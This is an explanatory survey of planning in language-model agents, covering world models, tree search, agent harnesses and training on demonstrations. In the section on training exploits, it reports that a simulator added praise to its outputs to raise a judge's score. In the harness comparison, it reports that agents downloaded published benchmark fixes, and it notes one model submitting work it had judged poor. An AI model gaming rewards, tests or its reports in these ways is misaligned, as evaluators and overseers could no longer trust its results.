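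Tree of Thoughts, which Yao and colleagues proposed at about the same time, searches over reasoning steps instead. Each node holds the text of a partial solution, the model judges how promising it looks, and a breadth-first or depth-first search decides which one to extend. A node for the three blocks might read "put C on the table, then B onto C", without stating where the blocks now are. The model would have to work that out each time it extended the plan. RAP records the new state, so it can rule out illegal moves and give the model a shorter problem that starts from the current state.

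Tree of Thoughts is easier to apply when a task has no clear "state", as in writing an essay. Later methods differ in what they score. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), ReST-MCTS* uses a model to score the reasoning so far, while Retro-Search continues from a step to a final answer and checks whether that answer is correct.

### Training a model to predict the next state

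RAP used a pretrained model without training it further. Researchers can also train a language model specifically as a world model, using records of agents acting in an environment. The training is still next-token prediction, but the model learns to predict the environment's response to an action, given that action and what came before it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, did this in five text environments. They had GPT-4o attempt tasks and kept both its failures and its successes, which gave them 40,000 trajectories for each of three rule-governed environments and 70,000 for a simulated online shop. For the fifth, which imitates software tools, they used 160,000 existing single-step examples. They then trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

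The table compares the trained 7-billion-parameter model with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received three examples in its prompt. The first two columns of figures show how often the predicted response matched the real one exactly. Li and colleagues also had seven other models act inside the trained world model, then repeated those actions in the real environment. The last column shows the success rate of the repeated actions divided by the rate the same models achieved when they worked in the real environment from the start.

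| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained model | Success after replay, relative to real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shop) | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from learning each environment's exact wording. GPT-5, for instance, predicted 13% of SciWorld responses without examples and 49% with three. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the world model also received a full description of the starting state, which can include things hidden from the agent, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The replay results are better evidence that the model had learned how the environments work, because a plan based on wrong predictions would usually fail when replayed.

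The rule-governed environments needed only about 20,000 trajectories, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned most of their rules. Accuracy in the shop kept improving up to about 70,000 trajectories, and in the tool environment it was still rising at 160,000. Stored knowledge is therefore a useful start, but a small model trained on the right trajectories can predict a particular environment better than a much larger general model.

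### Learning to act and predict together

An agent in reinforcement learning produces such records anyway. Each step contains an action and the observation that followed, but ordinary training uses only the action and the reward. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) train the same model on both, using the combined penalty

L = L_RL + λ L_WM

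L_RL is the usual penalty for the agent's actions, and L_WM is a penalty for poor predictions of the next observation. The weight λ is 1 minus the ratio of the average reward on a task to the maximum possible reward. Prediction therefore gets the most weight on tasks the agent usually fails, and that weight falls to zero as the agent masters them.

The choice of L_WM mattered because web pages contain product codes and random strings that nobody could predict. Under the standard penalty, −log p, a token with a probability of 0.01 produces a gradient of size 0.99 on the model's score for that token (its logit), so unpredictable tokens dominate training. Lu and colleagues instead use 1 − p, which reduces the gradient to about 0.01. They also ignore tokens whose probability is already above 0.2, and train only on the 75% of steps where the agent was least sure what to do.

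For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, joint training raised the success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% in ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% in WebShop, and it lengthened each training step by about 2%. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the records so that actions no longer matched their results, the success rate rose only to 72.2% in ALFWorld and 61.2% in WebShop. Most of the gain therefore came from learning what actions do. With the standard penalty, the agent did worse than it did without prediction training.

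The gains were mostly smaller for larger models, at 2.4 percentage points for one with 14 billion parameters in WebShop. The main exception was Llama 3.2 3B, which went from 4.0% to 62.2%. It had almost never succeeded before, so it had little reward to learn from, but it could learn to predict pages even from failed attempts. None of these agents searches or simulates anything in use, so knowing what actions do can evidently improve an agent's choices directly, without a separate procedure for comparing them.

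### Simulated environments

A good world model can also replace the environment in which another agent trains. Real environments can be slow, expensive or impossible to reset. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained two models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including computer terminals, search engines, software projects and Android phones. The Qwen Team, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba, collected more than 10 million trajectories and trained the models in three stages:

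1. Further pretraining on trajectories and specialist texts, in fields such as medicine and law, taught the models how environments respond.
2. Fine-tuning on about 7,000 examples taught them to reason before predicting a response.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded predictions that a judge model rated as close to the real response, and a smaller part of the reward came from programs that checked the answer.

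On the team's own benchmark, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, up from 54.7 before this training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. Every model did worst at simulating web search, where the best score was 37.8. A simulator can't infer what a page contains from general principles, and its training data may be out of date.

The simulator was still useful for training. The Qwen Team had it imitate 4,000 environments from OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents, and used reinforcement learning to train a smaller agent in the simulated environments. The agent's score on one test of such work rose from 47.9 to 55.0. When an ordinary Qwen model was the simulator instead, the score was 47.8.

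Faithful simulation wasn't always the most useful kind. For agents that call outside tools, plain simulation brought little or no gain. On one tool-use benchmark, the success rate fell slightly, from 32.4% to 31.5%. It rose to 36.1% when the simulator's instructions described the environment's hidden state and specified when to return errors or incomplete results.

For web search, the team invented entire worlds, such as a smartphone market in 2029 with models that don't exist. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search. The simulated search results also withheld full answers. On a benchmark that requires collecting facts from the real web, an agent trained this way scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine over the same early part of training. The first agent learned to open and read pages, while the second relied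 more on the short summaries in search results. This suggests that a well-designed exercise can train an agent better than an ordinary environment, but it doesn't show that the simulator predicts the real web well.

### Where predictions drift

Predictions used for planning have to be right about the actual environment. A predicted state can read well and still be useless. *MEMWM* (2026) gives the example of a kitchen with a clean mug on the countertop and an apple in the fridge. A prediction that swaps the two uses almost the same words as the correct one, so a measure based on shared words would give it a high score, but an agent relying on it to find the mug would go to the wrong place. In a shop, the equivalent error is a wrong price or product code.

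Even leading models make such errors in simple domains. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.4 predicts the next state in two standard planning domains. In a package-delivery domain, its candidate answers always included the correct state, but in a domain where a ferry carries cars one at a time, they included it only 56% of the time. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to whether it will apply a particular set of rules reliably.

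Errors matter more when a search feeds each prediction back into the model as the next starting point, and drift is worst where the environment contains many arbitrary facts. In Li and colleagues' simulated shop, the world model had to generate the search results itself, and GPT-4o's success after replay was only 56% of its success in the real shop. When the simulation started from real search results, the figure rose to almost 100%. This suggests looking facts up where possible and predicting only what follows from them.

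Drift also depends on which agent is acting. A world model trained on GPT-4o's attempts was less reliable for weaker agents, because they took actions that were rare in the training data. In SciWorld, GPT-4o-mini kept 49% of its real success rate after replay. This rose to 81% when the same number of training trajectories came from four different models. The problem is serious for search, which is partly meant to try unusual actions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text world models, reports the same difficulty in reinforcement learning, where an agent explores situations missing from its simulator's training data.

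*MEMWM* also includes results for RAP with a 7-billion-parameter model. RAP completed 28% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 17% for an agent that reasons and acts one step at a time. In WebShop it scored 11%, below the simpler agent's 15%. Search thus improved results in a household with regular rules but worsened them in a shop full of arbitrary details. An agent using a trained world model reached 49% in ALFWorld and 42% in WebShop, but these figures come from a different study, so the comparison is rough.

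### When search finds the model's mistakes

Search favors paths that score well, and a path can score well because it is good or because the model has mispredicted it. Suppose the model predicts the result of putting B onto C but leaves out that C is still on A. In the predicted state A is clear, so "A onto B" looks legal and seems to complete the tower in two moves. RAP gives a very large reward to any predicted state that satisfies the whole goal, so the search would choose this impossible plan.

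More search can raise the chance that a model accepts a bad plan. Assume that the model wrongly approves 5% of bad plans and that its errors are independent. If a search considers 10 bad plans, the chance that the model approves at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 bad plans, it is about 92%. If good plans are rare, a thorough search may therefore return a bad plan more often than a brief one does. An outside verifier with the correct rules would reject the bad plan, which is a strong reason to combine search with such a verifier wherever those rules exist.

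An experiment by Li and colleagues may show this effect. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task, so they had the world model predict whether each purchase would succeed before the agent made it. If it predicted failure, the agent kept shopping. This helped all seven agents, but more checks were not always better. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks, but only to 26% with up to fifty. Li and colleagues think repeated checks push the agent into situations that the world model covers less well. Wrong approvals could also contribute, since an agent allowed fifty checks has more chances to get one.

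Training can exploit errors in the same way. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team's simulator began adding praise to its predictions, such as a remark that an operation had completed with every field filled in correctly. This raised the judge model's rating without making the prediction more accurate. In response, the team had programs check some answers and told the judge which parts had to match the real response exactly.

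### The cost of looking ahead

The model must write out a state for each branch of the tree. In tests by Shlomi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 used 829 tokens per prediction, and a language model reached over the internet took 1.9 seconds per prediction. With two proposals per state and paths of four moves, 20 iterations could require 160 predictions, or about five minutes if they run one after another. A classical planner solves such a problem in a fraction of a second.

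Shlomi and colleagues tried to reduce the computation that prediction requires. Their system, EmbedPlan, converts the descriptions of a state and an action into lists of numbers, and a small network uses these to predict the numbers for the next state. EmbedPlan then picks the known state that matches most closely. Once it has processed the known states, a prediction takes about 0.17 milliseconds. On the ferry problems, EmbedPlan picked the right state from 128 candidates 99% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4.

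But EmbedPlan had trained on other moves from the problems it was tested on. On new ferry problems its accuracy fell to 12%, and in new domains it did little better than chance. It gained speed by giving up the broad knowledge that made language models attractive as world models.

Another option is to have a language model write the world model as a program. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a system that turns the written rules of a game into Python code and runs Monte Carlo tree search on it. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in most of the games tested. A program predicts quickly and consistently, and people can inspect it. This approach works for games and software tools with definite rules, but nobody can write down everything that might happen on the web.

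### Search inside the chain of thought

A reasoning model can also carry out some of this process in its chain of thought, where it can consider an action, predict the result, notice a problem and try something else. OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly all the ordinary Blocksworld tasks this way, without a separate program to manage a search tree. RAP with Llama-2 70B had solved about half of a nearly identical set. The models differ too much for this to be a fair test of the two methods, but o1-preview's result explains why an external tree became less attractive for such problems.

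Researchers have also trained language models to search their knowledge of the world deliberately. Li and colleagues describe Dyna-Mind, which turns search trees from real environments into reasoning texts that simulate several options, compare them and choose one. A model learns to imitate these texts, then practices in the environment, where it sees the results of its actions and can correct its predictions. Its success rose along with the accuracy of its simulations.

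The Qwen Team found a similar connection after training a model only to predict how environments respond. The model's success rate on a benchmark of terminal tasks rose from 33% to 40%, without further training as an agent. In one task, it had to set up a mailing list on a server that kept rejecting messages. Before training, the model wrongly expected the server to choose a delivery route and then check whether the address existed, so it kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. After training, it predicted the correct order, added the address to the list of known recipients and solved the task.

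Across the terminal tasks, the share of correct predictions in the model's reasoning rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. This is good evidence that reasoning models use predictions to choose actions, but a search involves more than predicting the result of one action. The team counted only the steps at which the model stated a prediction, so the result doesn't show how often the model looks ahead or compares several actions before choosing.

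## The view that goals, tools and a control program are enough

A third group thinks a capable language model can already pursue goals, because it has learned to imitate people who do. They therefore think it needs only a stated goal, some tools and a control program, and no further training.

### Imitating people who have goals

What people write depends on what they believe and want. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model therefore has to infer something about the writer to predict the text. He claimed that models sometimes form rough representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text the models produce.

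Andreas demonstrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets conflicted. Each article had one author, whose type was not labeled. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles. After the network had processed five statements of a new article, a simple classifier identified the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type of author, the network generated statements from that type's set 89% of the time.

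The network had no consistent beliefs of its own, but it could write like someone who did. Writing in line with a belief is much easier than working toward a goal despite setbacks. Andreas claimed only that models can simulate goal-directed behavior in some contexts.

The essayist Gwern goes further, arguing in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will turn systems that only give information into systems that act, because acting makes them more useful. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 imitated agents after training only on text prediction. After AutoGPT appeared in 2023, Gwern argued in a discussion of the post *AGI isn't just a technology* that all text comes from agents, so training on it amounts to behavioral cloning. Behavioral cloning means learning to act by copying what an expert did in each situation.

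Gwern was replying to a reader who found that language models showed surprisingly little agency, but the two partly meant different things by the word. Gwern pointed to models that write plans and control robots, while the reader was also asking about values and drives. The cloning argument has a weakness even when a user supplies the goals. A published program usually leaves out the failed attempts behind it, so copying it teaches a model little about recovering from mistakes. Gwern's *Guardian Angel* also argues that prompting a model with frozen weights will not produce a useful personal assistant.

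### The agency overhang

After GPT-4 came out in 2023, programmers built AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which had the model write its own next prompts. Some writers on AI safety warned of an "agency overhang", because GPT-4 was very good at many short mental tasks but could hardly carry out a plan with many steps. If it lacked only the right software, they argued, somebody might write that software within weeks, and planning ability could then jump without a larger model. A model that programmed well might even improve the software itself. They also allowed that new kinds of training could cause a jump.

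*LLMs as a Planning Overhang* (2024) describes a variant of this view in which separate goal-seeking agents would consult language models for plans and forecasts. Such agents would have good advice from the start, even if they planned badly themselves.

One part of these predictions can now be tested. If software was the main thing missing, a better harness should greatly improve a model's performance without any change to its weights.

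### The loop

Most language-model agents run a version of the loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed in *ReAct*. *MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a compact definition of what a harness does in such a loop. It consists of three procedures: C chooses what the model sees, U carries out the model's action, and T decides when to stop. Until T ends the run, the harness repeats

cₜ = C(sₜ),  aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ),  (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ)

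Here sₜ is the current state of the task, cₜ is the text that the model π receives, aₜ is the action it chooses, and oₜ is the observation that comes back.

ReAct let the model write thoughts as well as actions. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the prompt and can influence later choices. In this invented example, the goal is to make a program pass its tests.

| Step | Reasoning | Tool call | Result |
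|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out what is failing. | Run the tests | 1 of 212 fails: an invoice should total $108 but totals $100 |
| 2 | The total leaves out 8% tax. Plan: correct the tax formula, then test again. | Open the tax file | The formula is right and takes its rate from a settings file |
| 3 | The formula is fine. New plan: check the rate, correct it, then test again. | Open the settings file | The tax rate is 0 |
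| 4 | The rate should be 8%. | Change the rate to 0.08 | File saved |
| 5 | Check the repair. | Run the tests | All 212 pass |

The model then calls a "finish" tool and the loop ends. The change of plan in step 3 comes from the model, since the control program only passes commands and results back and forth.

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with PaLM-540B, a Google model, and put one to six worked examples in the prompt. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, the model succeeded 71% of the time with the best of six prompts and 57% on average. Without thoughts in the prompts, its best success rate was 45%. An older agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task succeeded 37% of the time.

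However, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that these gains depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the new task, not on alternating thoughts with actions or on what the thoughts contained. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could worsen the results. This is strong evidence against the view for the models of that period, because they needed a solved example of almost the same task.

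### What a tool result adds

Pretraining can give a model a lot of information about invoices, but not the fact that somebody set the tax rate to 0 in a particular project. Tools can show the current state of a file, shop or machine, and how the agent's actions have changed it. They also give access to private databases and to information about events after the model's training, which Plaat and colleagues list among the things missing from its weights.

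Yao and colleagues measured the benefit of tools on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They examined 50 wrong answers from ReAct, which could search Wikipedia, and 50 from a chain of thought without tools. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's.

Yet ReAct answered slightly fewer questions correctly, 27.4% against 29.4%. Unhelpful search results caused 23% of its failures, and reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions, caused 47%. A tool gives the model better information, but the model still has to choose a good search and try something different when that search fails.

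### Planning first, reviewing and taking notes

In the basic loop, the model can decide what to do one step at a time. Many harnesses instead prompt it to write a plan first, often as a to-do list, and then work through the items. The list keeps the goal in view and lets the model notice conflicts between steps before it acts.

A plan made at the start can rest on wrong guesses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an example in *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may have been reluctant to uncheck items it had already completed.

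After a failed attempt, a harness can also ask the model to write down what went wrong and include this review in the next prompt. The source of the criticism matters, because GPT-4's self-criticism often made its plans worse. In the trajectories that *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined, agents repaired errors when the harness returned a usable signal, of the kind a failed test gives. They often missed real errors when they checked finished work against criteria they had made up.

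*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use outside feedback. The benchmark has 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, such as building a board game and adding features to it. A scenario averages about 90 tool calls. Another language model played the user and explained which requirements the work had failed to meet. Allowing a second round of feedback raised the pass rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 28% to 53%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 9%, so how much the same feedback procedure helps can depend on the model.

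Long tasks also produce more text than a model can take in at once. Many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. Summaries can lose information, and agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) failed to use their instructions effectively after compaction. A safer method is to keep the goal, important decisions and unfinished work in a file that the agent can reopen. This works only if the model writes down the right information and rereads it.

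### The same model in different harnesses

Li and colleagues also ran several models in three harnesses on ten of the AgencyBench scenarios. The table shows the models' average scores out of 100.

| Model | AgencyBench's harness | Anthropic's harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
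| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |

Claude and GPT-5.2 each did best in their own maker's harness. Claude's advantage was large, but GPT-5.2 scored only 1.3 points higher than it did in AgencyBench's harness, a difference that means little with ten scenarios.

In a newer comparison, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) accounted for chance by repeating runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and little else. The main test was the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Liu and Han cut off internet access because, in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

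Repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks (the median across pairs of runs). Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 had no clear advantage in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. It solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks there, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

The choice of harness did matter for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, probably because it didn't let the model continue responses that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Costs also varied, and for one model the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

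A bad connection between harness and task can lower the success rate far more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73% with a full one. A model evidently needs a working interface, but engineering beyond that usually adds little to its success rate.

Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. METR compared time horizons, where a model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. It found no significant advantage for Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex over its own general-purpose harnesses. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) used 36 long AI research tasks and found that the harness mainly affected how consistent a model was between runs and did not change the ranking of the models.

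*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* disagrees and credits Claude Code and Codex with much of the recent progress in practical use. Both sides could be right, because METR's agents worked alone, whereas people who use these products often check the work and step in. A harness that makes it easier to check and step in could be very valuable without improving results on unattended tasks.

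Comparisons with a fixed model can also underrate a new harness, because the model may have adapted to another one. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a model on small web tasks and then reversed the order in which the harness listed the parts of each observation. The best action in every situation stayed the same, but the model's success rate fell from 85% to 19%. Some new harnesses made better results possible but did worse at first, and every one of these beat the original after the model had trained in it. Harness design may therefore help more when developers train the model along with it. But these results show that a trained model's skill can depend on details of its interface, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any clear goal and set of tools is enough.

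### What changed after AutoGPT

The agents of 2023 could often describe a sensible plan but not carry it out. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) reports that agents based on GPT-4 could divide a task into parts, browse the web and use cloud services. But they tried invalid commands, and the testers had to end some runs because the agent kept repeating almost the same command. Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't repair mistakes, completes 90 steps in a row about 1% of the time.

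Memory was another problem. GPT-4's standard version could take in about 8,000 tokens, so an agent like AutoGPT soon had to drop or shorten the record of its own work. By comparison, Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions alone now take up 16,600 tokens.

Better models helped, but gradually. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), the two best agent programs completed about half of their tasks with GPT-4o. The model sometimes wrote a valid plan but then stopped to ask for confirmation or declined to collect data from a website.

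Since 2023, developers have trained models to use tools and to reason before acting, and models can take in far more text. Harnesses have also gained better file tools and automatic compaction, but the improvements in the models seem to have mattered more. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard repairs when they used a year-old release of Claude Code, or removed its file-editing tools or its command line. They also cite a study of 35 successive releases of one harness, which found no significant gain for a fixed model, although token use nearly doubled. mini-SWE-agent, which performs about as well as the more elaborate products on most models, adds little to the loop from 2022.

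The agency overhang argument was right that people would quickly try to turn language models into agents. But the wrappers of 2023 did not make GPT-4 a reliable agent, and a simple loop became effective only with later models, which developers had trained to act. This is consistent with the argument's claim that new training would make models effective agents, and it counts against the idea that GPT-4 lacked only the right software.

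## The view that planning can be learned from demonstrations

A fourth group of researchers thinks language models can learn to plan from written demonstrations, and that they plan badly mainly because their training text so rarely includes any. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stream of Search (SoS)* that most training text records the outcome of a decision but not the process behind it, so it seldom shows anyone making a mistake and recovering.

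On this view, next-token prediction gave models their knowledge, so it should also teach them to plan once the training text contains good planning. Demonstrations also have a practical advantage, because they can show a model actions it would almost never take by chance.

### What the model imitates

Developers usually train on demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes the average, over all examples (x, y), of

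L_SFT = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the task, y is the demonstration, yₜ is its t-th token and π is the model. This is the same penalty used in pretraining, applied to a narrower set of texts, so the result depends heavily on what y contains. Researchers have tried four main kinds of demonstration. The table shows what each might look like for the three-block task, where C starts on A and the goal is to stack A on B on C.

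| What the model imitates | Invented example |
|---|---|
| An expert's trajectory | C to the table. B onto C. A onto B. |
| The record of a search | Try B onto C. Now only B can move, which leads back to the start. Go back. Try C to the table. Try B onto C. Try A onto B. Goal reached. |
| Reasoning that checks each step | C has nothing on it, so it can move to the table. Now A, B and C are all clear. B is clear and so is C, so B can go onto C. … |
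| An outline for another model | Clear A first, then build the tower from the bottom up. |

### Copying what an expert did

In the simplest method, a person or a strong model completes many tasks, and developers train a language model on records of the successful attempts. In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that one such method, AgentTuning, raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 39.5 to 67.3 out of 100 on household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, scored 75.5 without this training.

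Most of the gain carried over to unfamiliar settings. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, the score rose from 23 to 79 in settings like those in the training data and from 28 to 72 in new ones. The score for online shopping rose much less, from 56 to 63. A method that also learned from the model's failed attempts averaged 75.5, which suggests that successful examples alone leave out something useful.

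### Copying a search

A trajectory shows what the expert did, but not which alternatives the expert rejected. The second scheme includes these alternatives in the training text. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained small networks from scratch to imitate A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. The training text recorded each state that A\* added to the list or explored, with both costs, and ended with the shortest plan.

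On mazes, networks trained on these search records did better than larger networks trained only on finished plans, even with a tenth as many examples. The advantage was smaller on Sokoban. A network with 45 million parameters found a shortest plan for 87% of new puzzles after training on plans alone, and for 91% after training on search records.

Lehnert and colleagues then had the second network write 32 search records for each training puzzle. They kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, if it was shorter than the original record, and trained the network on the new set of records. After three rounds, this network, called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of the puzzles optimally and used 26.8% fewer search steps than A* itself. So a model can improve on the search it copied. However, a network 17 times as large trained only on plans reached 92%. Search records can also grow exponentially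 with the length of the plan.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a model to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They ran 12 simple search strategies on 500,000 problems and trained the model on the full records of these searches, including the 43% that failed. It solved 51% of new problems. A model trained only on correct solutions solved 26%, even though it had seen many more of them.

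This comparison favors the search records, because one record can contain many attempts and a finished solution contains only one. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) therefore gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation. The model trained on solutions could use it for many separate attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was right. This model now did better than the one trained on search records on Countdown, but worse on Sudoku.

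Qin and colleagues found that the Countdown model had copied the inefficiency of the search it was trained on, and tended to make many mistakes on the same problems where that search had made many. The model trained on solutions had no search to copy and usually needed fewer than ten attempts. Another part of the problem was that the search records spelled out too much. When the researchers cut the last step of each search from the text, so that the model had to work it out internally, it did about as well as the one trained on solutions. A model can evidently learn to backtrack from search records, but it also learns one particular way of searching, which may be a poor one.

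### Copying a check of every step

The third scheme addresses a different weakness, the tendency to write actions whose preconditions don't hold. Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, trained Llama-3-8B and GPT-4 in two phases:

1. **Explained examples:** The model learned from valid plans and deliberately broken ones, each with an explanation of why every action works or fails.
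2. **Checked attempts:** The model wrote its own plans as a chain of states and actions. The verifier VAL checked each step, and its verdicts guided further training, for up to 15 rounds.

Each round of the second phase first trained the reasoning and then the finished plan. The penalty for the reasoning counts the facts that differ between the state s the model wrote and the correct state s′:

d(s, s′) = |s \ s′| + |s′ \ s|

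The first term counts facts the model wrongly included, and the second counts facts it left out. If the model moves C from A to the table but still lists C as on A and omits that C is on the table, it has two facts wrong. A smaller penalty depends on the kind of error VAL reports.

The table shows how many of 100 new tasks in each domain Llama-3-8B solved. VAL marked these plans but gave the model no feedback.

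| Training | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| Explained examples only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Checked attempts only | 72% | 17% | 45% |
| Both, with VAL saying only whether steps are valid | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both, with VAL giving reasons | 94% | 64% | 79% |

GPT-4 scored similarly, at 91%, 59% and 78%. The middle scores are the most striking because Llama-3-8B is a small model and o1-preview had solved only 53% of a similar set. Training on explicit checks made these models much better at applying stated rules.

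It is less clear how much of this is learning from demonstrations. Explained examples alone account for most of the gain in Blocksworld but only 12 of the 68 points gained on deliveries. The rest required the model to practice and a verifier to correct it. The training examples also included Blocksworld, so the 94% was achieved on new tasks in a familiar domain. Verma and colleagues suggest using the trained model with an outside verifier, as in LLM-Modulo, which would then need fewer rounds of correction.

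Demonstrations can also contain errors. In one example that Verma and colleagues published, three blocks start on the table and the goal is to stack A on B on C. The explanation of why one plan fails is correct, but in the plan recommended instead, the hand puts A on B and then picks up B, which is impossible with A on top. HACKER made the same mistake in 1973. A single bad example probably does little harm, but supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy it as much as a good one.

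### Learning to write plans for another model

The fourth scheme separates planning from acting. Si and colleagues trained a small model, EAGLET, to outline the whole task. A second model reads this outline along with its instructions before it acts. Si and colleagues argue that agents choosing one step at a time tend to fall into aimless trial and error.

Expert trajectories don't come with outlines, so Si and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 write one for each trajectory. They tested the outlines on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary one and one that reinforcement learning had made much better at the tasks, and discarded any outline that lowered either version's score. They trained EAGLET to imitate the remaining outlines and the reasoning behind them, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding outlines that helped the two versions do better and giving larger rewards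 if the versions also took fewer steps.

| Model that acts | Average score alone | With EAGLET's outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 88.1 |

GPT-5 also needed fewer steps, 9.4 on average compared with 11.4. Surprisingly, EAGLET's guidance was useful to GPT-5 even though EAGLET has only 8 billion parameters, probably because it had been trained on these particular environments. Si and colleagues leave open whether its skill would transfer to very different tasks.

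Imitation produced only part of the benefit of EAGLET's outlines. With GPT-4.1 acting in ALFWorld, the average score was 75.5 without outlines, 79.6 with outlines from EAGLET trained only by imitation, and 84.0 after EAGLET was also trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 scored 79.5 when it wrote its own outlines, so imitation had brought the small planner about level with the much larger model. An outline also can't replace skill in carrying it out. Llama-3.1-8B improved more from imitating expert trajectories (to 67.3) than from reading EAGLET's outlines (to 59.4), and it did best with both (75.0).

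### States the expert never visited

Researchers in robotics and control knew long before language models that mistakes can compound when a learner imitates an expert. The examples only show what to do in situations the expert gets into. If the learner makes a mistake the expert wouldn't make, it can reach a situation that none of the examples covers. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the examples.

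In the three-block task, an expert always moves C to the table first. If a learner puts B onto C instead, it faces a pile that appears in none of the expert's trajectories. Developers could add examples for every arrangement of three blocks, but ten blocks have too many arrangements to cover.

The number of mistakes can grow much faster than the length of the task. Suppose a learner makes a mistake on 1% of steps in familiar situations, but gets every step wrong after its first mistake. On average, it gets about 0.5 steps wrong in a 10-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task. If it could recover immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to εT², where ε is the error rate and T is the number of steps.

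This is a worst case, and language models often do better. Lehnert and colleagues' networks wrote search records thousands of tokens long without a wrong token for more than 90% of test mazes. Pretraining also exposes a model to text about many kinds of trouble, and search records include dead ends. But the learner may reach dead ends that the algorithm that produced the records did not. An agent's mistakes can also change its surroundings in ways that no demonstration covers, for instance by deleting a file.

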